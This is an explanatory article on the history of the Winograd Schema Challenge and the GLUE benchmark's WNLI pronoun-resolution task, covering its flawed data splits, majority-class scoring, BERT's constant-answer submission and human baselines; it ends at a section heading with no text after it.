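# GLUE's WNLI task and the measurement of pronoun resolution in language models

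## Pronouns as a test of understanding, 1972 to 2017

WNLI (Winograd Natural Language Inference) is a small English test of pronoun resolution, which means working out which person or thing a pronoun refers to. It was one of nine tasks in GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests released in 2018 with a public leaderboard. For about a year, no program on the leaderboard beat the score for giving the same answer to every question. In mid-2019, scores rose to about 90% in roughly two months. The kind of sentence WNLI uses and the argument over what a program shows by getting such sentences right are both much older than GLUE.

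The sentences go back to Terry Winograd, who around 1970 wrote a program at MIT that answered questions and carried out commands in ordinary typed English. His *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* explained how the program combined grammar, context and general information about the world to decide what a sentence meant. His 1972 book *Understanding Natural Language* includes a sentence with a pronoun that grammar alone cannot resolve: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Most readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators, though the structure of the sentence is the same. Readers work this out from what they know about permits, demonstrations and town councils. Winograd noted that a translator into French would have to decide whom "they" refers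 to, because French has a masculine and a feminine "they".

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made up entirely of such pairs. He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern complained in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a fuller version of the proposal from 2012, that the Turing test depends on deception and that programs get by on jokes, puns and evasions. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz cited Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that in 2014 persuaded ten of thirty judges that it was human after five minutes of shallow chat. A program can't use these tactics to answer a multiple-choice question. Levesque's best-known question asks what is too large in the sentence "The trophy doesn't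 fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The answer is the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" changes it to the suitcase.

Levesque and his co-authors had also looked at an existing test, recognizing textual entailment, which researchers now mostly call natural language inference (NLI). A program gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. If the premise reports that Edvard Munch's painting "The Scream" was recovered, it follows that Munch painted it. Levesque and colleagues liked the format but thought "follows" was too imprecise. Nearly everyone would agree that the painting was worth more than $1,000, but strictly the premise does not entail it. A question about a pronoun avoids this problem, so it is a little odd that WNLI later put the schemas into premise-and-hypothesis form.

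### The conditions, and why the sentences come in pairs

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list six conditions that a pair of sentences must meet to count as a Winograd schema. In slightly plainer words:

1. The sentences differ in a word or two and nowhere else.
2. Each has two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. Read naturally, the pronoun refers to one noun phrase in the first sentence and to the other in the second.
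4. The meanings of single words do not settle the matter. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, because pills cannot be pregnant. Linguists call such limits on which words go together selectional restrictions.
5. Nor does the frequency with which words turn up together. A racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast fails, because "racecar" and "fast" so often appear near each other.
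6. Both sentences sound natural and are easy for people, ideally so easy that a reader never notices the ambiguity.

Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the noun nearest the pronoun or the subject of the sentence, picks the same noun in both sentences of a pair, because the rest of the wording is identical. The correct nouns differ, so a rule that always picks one of the two candidates gets exactly one sentence of each pair right and scores exactly 50% over a set of complete pairs. In the test as Levesque planned it, a program is given only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. The rule's expected score is still 50%, the same as for tossing a coin, though on a test of 60 items luck will typically move the result by six or seven points either way.

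This protection covers only clues that the two sentences share, not clues in the changed word itself. "Fast" goes with the racecar and "slow" with the bus, so a program that counts which words occur together gets both sentences right. The separate bans on selectional restrictions and on word frequency are meant to exclude such pairs. Levesque and colleagues wanted schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test over a large body of text would give the answer. It is hard to check whether a given pair meets this standard because, as Kocijan and colleagues point out, the original proposal did not specify which body of text to use, and Google's results vary by user and over time. Researchers later found schemas in the published collection that fail this standard.

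### A small collection and a single contest

Levesque's first paper contained eighteen schemas. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the others in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month and writing three schemas each day. The public collection now holds 150. A version in a stricter machine-readable format, called WSC285, contains 285 separate sentences. Many papers report results only on the first 273, or WSC273. The last twelve were added later, and *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers left them out so they could compare their scores with those of earlier systems.

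The inventors had expected to produce schemas in large numbers, but the work was slow. Davis's *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas* lists attempts that did not work. One begins "Tom's books are full of mistakes" and goes on to say that some of them are quite foolish, or quite worthless. It fails because "foolish mistakes" is a stock phrase. In another, Frank is jealous when Bill says that he is the winner, and "he" is clearly Bill. If Frank is pleased instead, he may have won himself or he may be happy for Bill. A schema about a flower pot and a garage, one of them full of tools, was in the public collection for a while before readers objected that it was confusing. English pronoun conventions can also override common sense. Once a writer has added that the trophy is an awkward shape, "it" in "and it is too small" no longer reads as referring to the suitcase.

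So the collection stayed small, which hardly mattered for its original purpose of distinguishing human-level performance from guessing. Kocijan and colleagues calculate that a program with a true accuracy of 95%, about the human level, would have around a one in 10<sup>36</sup> chance of scoring 50 or lower on 100 items. But a set that size is poorly suited to determining whether a program that scores 55% is better than one that scores 52%.

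The test was run publicly once, on 11 July 2016, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Nuance Communications, a speech-technology company, offered a $25,000 prize. Because schemas were so laborious to write, the organisers began with a round of 60 pronoun disambiguation problems, which were easier to produce. These were mostly passages from books with a difficult pronoun but no twin sentence. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did". A program needed to score at least 90% to reach a second round with real schemas. This threshold was close to human performance. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 volunteers gave the intended answer 91% of the time on a larger pool of problems and schemas.

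Four teams entered six systems. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, reported these results:

| Entrant | Correct out of 60, as run | With corrected input files |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dhondt | 27 (45.0%) | |
| Denis Robert | 19 (31.7%) | |
| Nicos Isaak | 29 (48.3%) | |
| Quan Liu, system 1 | 28 (46.7%) | 48.3% |
| Quan Liu, system 2 | 29 (48.3%) | 58.3% |
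| Quan Liu, system 3 | 27 (45.0%) | 58.3% |

The 58% usually quoted for the contest comes from the last column. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had disrupted Liu's systems on a handful of questions, and no system scored above 48% on the files as first supplied. Random guessing would score below 50% because some passages had three or more candidates. It would score about 44% on the pool of 108 problems from which the organisers drew the 60. If the 60 had the same mix, 58% is a little over two standard deviations above guessing and 48% is within one.

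Liu's team used word representations built to capture cause and effect. Their method may have worked slightly, but it scored only 52.8% on WSC273, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other entrants mostly relied on hand-built knowledge that covered the published examples, and Kocijan and colleagues say that those systems did no better than chance on new ones. No program qualified for the second round, so none was tested on Winograd schemas in the only contest held under the name Winograd Schema Challenge.

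### Early warnings

Some people doubted the test well before any program could do it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "a whole host of new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without progress on the problem of understanding. He liked Winograd's sentence but considered it one type of example among thousands, and he thought a prize would draw clever engineers to that one type. Two months later the language-processing researcher Ed Hovy told Leora Morgenstern that this was very likely the sort of problem a smart graduate student could solve with the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built what he and his co-authors describe as the first system to do much better than chance.

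In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis (2015) described the worst case as a program that could answer halves of schemas and do nothing else, which would be useless and would waste everyone's time. He thought this might happen if there were only finitely many schemas, apart from trivial variations, and someone listed them all, or if some quirk of style in his own schemas gave the answers away. But he thought a trick of this kind was unlikely to get a high score, because a contestant sees only one sentence of each pair, and without the other sentence it is just another hard pronoun to resolve.

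He also considered safeguards, including mixing schema halves with an equal number of difficult pronouns from natural text. A trick that worked only on schemas would score 100% on the schemas and 50% on the other pronouns, or 75% overall, so it would fail if the pass mark were about 85%. He preferred this to making programs explain their answers, which Charles Ortiz and others had suggested in 2013. People are not good at explaining such answers either. For example, if asked how they know that the upper of two sacks has to come off first, they will say that it was on top.

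Davis and Hofstadter disagreed about the rules and, more fundamentally, about what success with pronouns would show. Davis wrote that if statistical techniques were enough for pronouns, he would be ready to believe that they were enough for intelligence generally. Hofstadter expected programs to master pronouns while the rest of language understanding remained unsolved. The 2016 results could not settle the question because no program could yet resolve pronouns well.

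### Training, testing and BERT

The programs that later did well had learned from examples, and their scores are hard to understand without some machine learning vocabulary. A training set is a batch of examples with answers that an algorithm uses to adjust the program. Researchers use a second batch, the development set (or validation set), to compare versions of the program and choose settings. The published score comes from a third batch, the test set, which should play no part in either step.

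Training, development and test sets are kept separate because a program can memorise its training examples, and because researchers who try many versions on the same items will tend to pick one that scored well by luck. Trichelair and colleagues calculated in 2018 that if ten programs guess at random on the Winograd collection, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the best of them scores above 55%. A development set guards against this only if it resembles the test set. If the two differ systematically, a good development score may not predict a good test score.

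Levesque and colleagues deliberately supplied no training set. They meant the test for programs whose developers claimed to have already solved pronoun resolution, and they saw no point in training a program on schemas as such.

Scores are also compared with a baseline, usually at least the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If 70 of 100 questions have the answer "no", a program that always answers "no" scores 70%. On schema halves picked at random, the same strategy scores about 50%. A score of 60% would therefore be modestly above the baseline on the schemas but below it on the other test.

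BERT, which Jacob Devlin and three colleagues at Google published in October 2018, is a good example of how the newer programs worked. It is a pretrained language model, a neural network that first learns to predict words in a large body of text and is then adapted to a particular task. BERT learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. The training software picks 15% of the words and word pieces, blanks out most of them, replaces a few with random words and leaves a few unchanged. The network then uses the words on both sides of each picked position to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. In "she poured the ___ into her cup", "tea" should get a high probability and "piano" a very low one.

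The penalty, or loss, at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the original word. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's parameters, about 340 million in the large version, to lower the loss. This is masked-word prediction, and it needs no human labelling because the text supplies the answers. BERT's pretraining also included judging whether one passage directly followed another in the original text.

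Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of a particular task. For NLI, the premise and hypothesis go into the network as a single string, with a marker at the front and a separator between them. A small new layer turns the network's output at the front marker into a probability for each possible label. The loss is again −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability of the correct label, and training adjusts both the new layer and all the old parameters over a few passes through the examples. A few hundred examples may not provide much to learn from. If nothing the model learns from the sentences helps predict the label, its loss is lowest when it gives each label a probability equal to that label's share of the training set, so it always answers with the most common label.

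## How Winograd schemas became a GLUE task, 2018

Most language-understanding programs of the mid-2010s were built for one task. A research group would build one network to judge whether film reviews were favourable and another to compare questions, and neither worked well on text unlike its training data. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, contrasted this with people, who use the same knowledge of a language for everything they read. The team, from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind, created the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) to measure how well a single program could do on many different tasks.

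They took all nine tasks from existing datasets, though they reworked some of them. An earlier suite, SentEval, accepted only programs that turned each sentence separately into a list of numbers. GLUE accepted any program that could read one or two sentences and give an answer. The tasks, with the rounded sizes that Wang and colleagues give, are:

| Task | What the program judges | Training items | Test items |
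|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | 1,800 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| STS-B | How close two sentences are in meaning, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 391,000 |
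| MNLI | Whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 | 20,000 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question | 108,000 | 5,700 |
| RTE | Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise that contains an ambiguous pronoun | 634 | 146 |

(The organisers later released a revised version of QNLI.)

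Wang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with training sets of different sizes. A network trained on a single task with only a few hundred or a few thousand examples should do badly, and one that carries over knowledge from other tasks should do better, so they expected the small tasks to eventually make separate training uncompetitive. WNLI was the most extreme case, with about a quarter as many training examples as the next smallest task.

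To enter, a team ran its program on the test items and uploaded the answers to the GLUE website, which scored them and posted the result on a public leaderboard. For four of the tasks, including WNLI, nobody had published the correct answers. The site also limited each user to two submissions a day, so that teams could not improve their scores by trial and error.

A program's place on the leaderboard depended on a plain average of its nine task scores, each on a scale up to 100. Where a task had two measures, such as accuracy and a second statistic called F1, the site averaged those first. In symbols, with *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>9</sub> for the task scores:

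overall score = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>9</sub>) / 9

GLUE's overall score is a macro-average, which weights every task equally regardless of size, so WNLI's 146 test items count for as much as QQP's 391,000. One more correct answer on WNLI adds 0.68 points to the task score and 0.076 to the overall score. The same gain on QQP takes roughly 2,700 more correct answers. A program with 65.1 on WNLI and a perfect score on every other task would score 96.1 overall.

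### Turning a pronoun into a yes-or-no question

In the original challenge, a program reads a sentence and picks what a pronoun in it refers to. In most GLUE tasks, a model labels a pair of sentences. Wang and colleagues wanted the schemas to fit this format, so they recast them as natural language inference.

One schema in the public collection consists of the sentences "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" and "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset". Jim is the upset one in the yelling sentence, and Kevin is the upset one in the comforting sentence. To convert a sentence, one replaces "he" with each candidate in turn, which gives "Jim was so upset" and "Kevin was so upset". Each of these becomes a hypothesis, with the original sentence as its premise, and the program has to say whether the hypothesis follows. The whole schema yields four items:

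| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset. | Jim was so upset. | entailment |
| Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset. | Kevin was so upset. | not entailment |
| Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset. | Jim was so upset. | not entailment |
| Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset. | Kevin was so upset. | entailment |

The hypothesis is only the clause with the pronoun in it. Hugging Face's *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*, a description of the data on a site that hosts datasets, gives an example. In the premise, someone pushes a pin through a carrot and pulls it out again, after which "it had a hole". The hypothesis is "The carrot had a hole", and the label is "entailment".

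The conversion keeps the protection against shortcuts that Levesque built into the pairs, as long as the four items stay together. "Jim was so upset" appears once with each label, as does "Kevin was so upset", so a program that reads only the hypothesis gets two of the four right. A program that reads only the premise also gets two right, because each premise has one true hypothesis and one false one. Counting shared words doesn't help either, since nearly every word of the hypothesis is in the premise whether the hypothesis is true or false.

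The hypotheses repeat in the Jim and Kevin schema because the word that changes is outside the pronoun's clause. In the trophy schema that word is inside the clause, so one sentence has the hypothesis "The trophy is too large" and the other has "The trophy is too small". The two items made from a single sentence still share a premise and have opposite labels.

The new format also brought back some of the vagueness that Levesque and colleagues had disliked in "follows". A man who comforts an upset friend may be upset himself, so the original sentence neither supports nor contradicts "Jim was so upset". Even "Kevin was so upset" follows only if one accepts the natural reading of "he". People seem to have had little trouble with this. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave paid online workers short instructions and 20 practice items, then collected five answers to each of 145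 WNLI test items. The majority answer matched the official label 95.9% of the time. WNLI's problems came much more from how its makers divided and scored the items than from the wording.

### Why development scores fell below chance

The public files hold 634 training items by the paper's count (635 by Hugging Face's) and 71 development items.

Suppose the training set pairs the yelling sentence with "Jim was so upset", and the development set pairs the comforting sentence, which differs by one word, with the same hypothesis. A network with millions of parameters can easily memorise 634 examples. If it gives the development item the label it memorised for the training item, "entailment", it is wrong.

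The four-item table shows that this pattern is general. Each item shares a complete sentence with two of the others, which both have the opposite label, and shares neither sentence with the one item that has the same label. So if three of the four are in the training set, the closest matches to the fourth both point to the wrong answer. Balanced labels make this unavoidable, because removing one item from a group with two of each label leaves two items with the opposite label and one with the same label.

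Wang and colleagues describe the development set as "adversarial", a word that researchers normally use for test items chosen on purpose to defeat a program. Here it was an accident, which they attribute to "a data quirk". The GLUE website's FAQ also has an entry for people with odd results on WNLI or QQP.

The effect is very large in the scores of GLUE's own baselines, the fairly simple programs that the organisers ran to give others something to beat. Most were versions of a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. Some versions added word representations from ELMo or CoVe, two earlier pretrained networks, and some added attention, a mechanism that compares each word of one sentence with each word of the other. The organisers trained every version in two ways, separately for each task and jointly on all nine. These are the percentages correct on WNLI's development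 set:

| Network | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 56.3 | 9.9 |
| BiLSTM with ELMo | 56.3 | 14.1 |
| BiLSTM with CoVe | 54.9 | 32.4 |
| BiLSTM with attention | 60.6 | 9.9 |
| BiLSTM with attention and ELMo | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| BiLSTM with attention and CoVe | 57.7 | 29.6 |

A score of 9.9% is 7 correct answers out of 71. Random guessing would get about 35 right, give or take about four, and would almost never get as few as 7. A program can only be wrong this consistently if it has learned something about the items, and these networks had evidently learned the training labels.

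The 7 correct answers also allow a rough estimate of how many development items had a misleading near-copy in the training set. If a network is always wrong on those items and right half the time on the rest, that score implies about 57 items with a near-copy and about 14 without. A random split of the 705 items would produce a similar result, about 64 items with a near-copy, because each development item's partner would have a 90% chance of landing in the training set.

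The networks trained separately on each task mostly scored near 56% on WNLI, probably because they had learned almost nothing from it. Seven of the seventeen baselines, counting five ready-made sentence encoders the organisers also tested, scored exactly 56.3%, or 40 out of 71. That is almost certainly the score for answering "not entailment" every time. The organisers stopped training when the development score stopped improving. When a network trains on WNLI alone, that score falls as soon as the network starts to memorise, so the procedure keeps a version that has learned next to nothing. Joint training continued as long as the average over all nine tasks was improving, and the organisers gave extra weight to errors on the small tasks, so the jointly trained networks had plenty of opportunity to memorise WNLI.

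### What this did to the choice of models

WNLI's development set favoured the version of a model that had learned least from the training data, even if a better version had begun to learn something useful about pronouns while memorising the labels.

The problem also affected the other eight tasks, because the organisers used the nine-task average on development data to decide when to stop joint training and to choose the best of three training runs. A drop from 56.3 to 9.9 on WNLI lowers that average by 5.2 points, more than most of the improvements the organisers were trying to detect.

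The BiLSTM with attention and ELMo was the strongest of the baselines under joint training, and its development results show how far this could go:

| | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all nine tasks | 67.9 | 67.3 |
| Average without WNLI | 69.4 | 72.9 |

Separate training looks slightly better on the development average when WNLI is included, but joint training is ahead by 3.5 points when it is left out. Joint training also did better on the test set, scoring 69.0 overall against 64.8 for separate training in the first version of the paper. One of the paper's main findings was that joint training works better, but a reader who had only the development averages for this network would have concluded the opposite because of WNLI's 71 sentence pairs.

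A program could also exploit the fault by finding the most similar training item for each development item and giving the opposite label. If a network that repeats what it has memorised gets 9.9%, one that reverses every answer gets 90.1%. A team that saw this score might think it had solved the task, but the trick would not work on the test set, whose items are not near-copies of the training items. So neither a very low nor a high development score on WNLI shows how well a program resolves pronouns.

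### A test set of another kind

A Stanford course handout (2020) describes the usual method as creating a dataset by a single process and then dividing it into training and test sets. The two sets should then resemble each other. WNLI's training items come largely from the public schemas, but for the test set, the inventors of the Winograd Schema Challenge privately supplied new examples from works of fiction.

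Half the items in the training set are labeled "entailment", compared with only 35% in the test set. The majority-class baseline, which always answers "not entailment", scores 65.1% on the test set. This corresponds to 95 of the 146 items, which leaves 51 labeled "entailment".

Wang and colleagues do not explain the imbalance, but those counts suggest that it came from sentences with more than two candidates. A sentence with two candidates gives one true hypothesis and one false one, so a set of only such sentences is always balanced. A sentence with three candidates gives one true and two false. If every pronoun in the test set has exactly one correct candidate, there are 51 pronouns with an average of 2.9 candidates each. That looks much more like the 2016 contest's pronoun disambiguation problems, most of which had no twin sentence, than like Winograd schemas.

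If the test items have no twins, they lack protection against simple rules. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" could score above or below chance on separate passages from novels, depending on how the novelists wrote.

The imbalance makes scores below the baseline hard to interpret. A program's accuracy on the test set is

accuracy = 0.349 × *a* + 0.651 × *b*

where *a* is the share of "entailment" items it gets right and *b* is the share of "not entailment" items it gets right. A program that always says "not entailment" has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and scores 65.1%. One that always says "entailment" scores 34.9%, and one that tosses a coin scores about 50%. None of the three knows anything about pronouns, and the 30-point spread depends only on how often they say no. A program that gets 62% of both kinds right does know something, but its score of 62% is below the baseline.

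The balanced training set makes this worse. A network that has learned little from it will tend to give each label a probability of about one half, so nothing leads it to predict "not entailment" as often as this test set requires. Because the paper published the 35–65 split, a team could manually bias its program towards "not entailment", but that would raise the score without making the program better at resolving pronouns.

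### Marking each candidate separately

The website scored each item separately, even when two or three items came from the same pronoun. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, there is no "systematic correspondence" between a program's score on WNLI and its score on the original task.

In the original task, a program has to choose one referent, so if it picks Jim as the upset one, it also rejects Kevin. In WNLI, it can accept both or reject both and still get one of the two items right. A program that answers "not entailment" to every item scores 65.1% on WNLI without ever identifying what a pronoun refers to. It would score zero on the original task because it would give no answer.

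A program that does choose is at a disadvantage. Suppose it picks one candidate for each of the 51 pronouns, says "entailment" for that one and "not entailment" for the others. Each correct choice makes all of that pronoun's items right. Each wrong choice causes two errors, because the program accepts a false hypothesis and rejects the true one. If it makes *w* wrong choices, then

accuracy = 1 − 2*w* / 146

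A program that picks one candidate per pronoun scores 65.1% if it makes 51 errors, which means about 25 or 26 wrong choices. So a program that resolves half of the pronouns correctly gets the same WNLI score as one that does no pronoun resolution. Half is a fair result, because with an average of 2.9 candidates per pronoun, guessing would get a little over a third right and score about 55% on WNLI.

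These figures assume one correct candidate per pronoun, but the general point holds without that assumption. For a program that picks one candidate each time, the WNLI baseline is much harder to beat than guessing. A program could make real progress on pronouns, in the sense Levesque cared about, without scoring above 65.1%.

The test set has only 146 items, which adds to the difficulty. If a program's true accuracy is about 65%, chance typically shifts its score by four percentage points in either direction. A score of 62% or 68% would therefore be weak evidence about whether the program has any ability to resolve pronouns.

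### Where the baselines' 65.1 came from

The first version of the GLUE paper gave the baselines' actual test scores on WNLI. Nine of the seventeen scored exactly 65.1%, presumably because they answered "not entailment" to every or nearly every item. The other eight scored between 55.5% and 64.4%. The lowest score came from the separately trained BiLSTM with attention, the same kind of network that had the highest development score, 60.6%. With so few items that may be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to trust the development set. The jointly trained networks, which did so badly in development, scored between 62.3% and 65.1% on the test.

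In a revised version from February 2019, all the baselines have 65.1 in the WNLI column. None of the networks had beaten the majority-class baseline, so Wang and colleagues replaced their predictions with the majority answer and said so in the text. The score is therefore the percentage of test examples with the majority label, though a reader who looks only at the table could easily take it as a measurement of each network's performance.

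Replacing a network's predictions with the majority answer loses some information. A network that scored 55.5% had not given the same answer throughout, and its separate scores on the two labels might have shown whether it could tell true hypotheses from false ones. After the replacement, readers cannot tell from the table whether a network had no such ability, had some that the imbalance concealed, or had memorised the training set.

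For a team competing on the leaderboard, though, the majority answer was the sensible choice. A genuine attempt that scored 55.5% on WNLI would lower the overall score by 1.1 points compared with answering "not entailment" for all 146 examples, and teams could not tell from the development set which attempts would fail. BERT's October 2018 entry also scored 65.1 on WNLI.

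## What BERT's majority-class score recorded, October 2018 to May 2019

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) explain in an appendix to *BERT* that they "always predicted the majority class" on WNLI for their GLUE submission, which meant entering "not entailment" for every test item. The resulting score of 65.1 does not measure BERT's performance, because a one-line program with no language model would have scored the same.

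The BERT paper gave two reasons for submitting the majority class as its answer to every WNLI example. The GLUE website had acknowledged problems with the dataset's construction, and every trained system on the leaderboard had scored below 65.1, the accuracy of always predicting the majority class. The paper also left "the problematic WNLI set" out of its main results table, citing fairness to GPT, a pretrained language model that OpenAI had released earlier in 2018.

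The official averages were 80.5 for BERT and 72.8 for GPT, a lead of 7.7 points, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. The paper's table leaves out WNLI and gives averages of 82.1 and 75.1, a lead of 7.0. GPT's entry presumably contained real predictions for WNLI, which scored below the baseline, so BERT gained slightly in the official comparison by not attempting the task. The two averages also differ because the table counts MNLI's two test sets separately and uses one measure for some tasks where the leaderboard averages two. By the leaderboard's method, BERT averages about 82.4 on the other eight tasks, so the constant answer on WNLI lowered its overall score by 1.9 points.

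In their timeline of the Winograd Schema Challenge, Kocijan and colleagues write under 2018 that BERT-based systems did no better on WNLI than guessing the most frequent class, and they cite the GLUE paper. That paper's main results table covers BiLSTM networks and older sentence encoders, but not BERT, and its WNLI scores come from majority-class answers that the organisers substituted for the systems' own. The timeline is right about BERT's leaderboard score, but it could easily lead later readers to think that someone had trained BERT on the task and submitted the result.

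### Networks that did train on WNLI

Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018) did train BERT on WNLI, in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, to find out which kinds of pretraining help most with language tasks. They pretrained networks on tasks such as translation, predicting the next word and judging entailment, then trained a separate copy of each network on every GLUE task, for a total of 477 trained models. The networks were BiLSTMs, BiLSTMs on top of ELMo, and the smaller version of BERT with an extra round of training on another task.

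These are their results on WNLI's development set, where always answering "not entailment" scores 56.3%:

| Network | Versions listed | Lowest score | Highest score | Versions scoring 56.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 21 | 11.3 | 56.3 | 1 |
| BiLSTM with ELMo | 19 | 11.3 | 54.9 | 0 |
| BERT | 18 | 43.7 | 56.3 | 9 |

No version beat the baseline. The BiLSTMs' very low scores come from the same memorising that had lowered the scores of GLUE's own baselines. Wang, Hula and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.21 between a network's WNLI score and its overall GLUE score, which they attributed to the better networks overfitting WNLI more. With only about twenty networks, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

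By contrast, nine of the eighteen BERT versions scored 56.3 and seven scored 43.7. A score of 43.7 is 31 out of 71, the result of answering "entailment" every time. So these sixteen versions almost certainly each gave a single answer to the whole development set. WNLI's training labels are evenly split, so they don't favor either constant answer. If a network has learned nothing from the sentences, which answer it gives is more or less luck.

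A test result in the same paper fits this explanation. One BERT version, which was first trained on all the GLUE tasks together, scored 43.7 on the development set and 34.9 on the test set. A program that always answered "entailment" would get the same two scores. The team's policy was to replace the predictions of any model below the baseline with the most common label, and the overall average in that row is correct only if the WNLI score is 65.1. The 34.9 therefore looks like the model's real score, reported by mistake.

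So there is some evidence that BERT, fine-tuned in the usual way on WNLI's 634 examples, learned nothing useful. This evidence comes mostly from 71 badly chosen development items and from the smaller BERT, but it supports the timeline's claim better than the leaderboard score does.

### How well people did

Nangia and Bowman reported the human scores in May 2019; Samuel Bowman was also one of GLUE's organisers. They paid workers on an online platform an average of about $17 an hour for the main task. To qualify, a worker had to get at least 65% right on 20 practice items from the development set. This requirement was deliberately easy to meet, since workers could see the correct answers and change their own. The human scores used the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test items per task. People scored 87.1 on GLUE overall and 95.9 on WNLI, their second-highest score on the nine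 tasks.

A majority vote of five people is usually more accurate than one person. If the workers made mistakes independently, each would need to be right only about 82% of the time for the majority to be right on 96% of items. But people tend to get the same hard items wrong, so the typical worker was probably more accurate than that. In a 2015 study that Nangia and Bowman cite, David Bender tested online workers on the public Winograd schemas and found an average accuracy of 92.1%.

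The best system on the leaderboard at the time, which Nangia and Bowman call BigBird, was a relative of BERT trained on several tasks together. It scored 83.9 overall, 3.2 points below people. Its WNLI score was 65.1, exactly what a system would get by giving the same answer to every item. Without WNLI, averaging the other eight tasks by the leaderboard's method gives 85.9 for people and 86.2 for BigBird. BigBird had a small advantage, perhaps about 0.2 points, because it was tested on the revised version of QNLI, so the two were roughly level. The whole human lead on GLUE in May 2019 therefore came from WNLI, which had 146 test items.

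Nangia and Bowman also give scores for the items on which all five workers agreed. BERT scores higher on this subset for most tasks, as one would expect if these items are clearer. On WNLI its score drops from 65.1 to 59.3, and the gap between people and BERT grows from 30.8 points to 38.2. If BERT's entry answered "not entailment" throughout, its score on any subset is the share of "not entailment" items there. The drop would then mean that the workers reached full agreement more often on true hypotheses than on false ones, and would not show that BERT does especially badly on pronouns that people find easy.

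### Broken data or a blind spot

By the spring of 2019, researchers had two explanations for why WNLI scores had not improved. Nangia and Bowman complained that several papers with new methods for GLUE, such as BERT's, excused their poor WNLI results by calling the dataset broken. They argued instead that tasks with little training data and no simple cues were "a serious (and sometimes unacknowledged) blind spot" for neural networks.

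The misleading development set and the imbalanced test set were good evidence that something was wrong with the data, and they are enough to explain why a team would give up and submit a constant answer. But they don't make the test questions bad. If many of the official labels had been wrong or arbitrary, workers with a few minutes' practice would not have matched 95.9% of them.

The human score is also the main evidence for a blind spot, since people learned the task from 20 examples. To see how much a shortage of examples hurts BERT, Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned the large version on reduced training sets for the other tasks. These are some of the test scores:

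| Task | All examples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.9 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| QNLI (finding answers) | 92.7 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| MNLI (entailment, three labels) | 86.7 | 76.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| RTE (entailment, two labels) | 70.1 | 69.2 | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 60.5 | 57.6 | 49.0 | 37.2 |

(The MNLI row is for test items from the same kinds of text as the training set. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, so its "5,000" column is a rerun on all of them.)

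BERT does much worse with less training data, and its accuracy on MNLI falls by 25 points. But with 500 examples it still picks the right one of three labels on MNLI 62% of the time, so it can learn something from a training set about as small as WNLI's. A shortage of examples therefore can't fully explain its WNLI score.

The schemas themselves may explain part of the rest. In most datasets, similar sentences tend to have the same label, so a model can make some progress by learning which words go with which answer. Winograd schemas are designed so that the most similar items have opposite labels. A network can learn almost nothing from a few hundred of them unless it can already resolve pronouns and only needs to learn what the task is.

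The comparison with people is also uneven because the workers had written instructions and a lifetime of resolving pronouns, while BERT had to infer from the labels alone that the task was about a pronoun. A failure on WNLI could mean that BERT lacked the knowledge to resolve the pronouns, or that it had some of that knowledge but fine-tuning did not connect it to the labels. Other researchers were already testing language models on the original schemas without fine-tuning, and their results help separate these possibilities.

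### Language models on the original schemas

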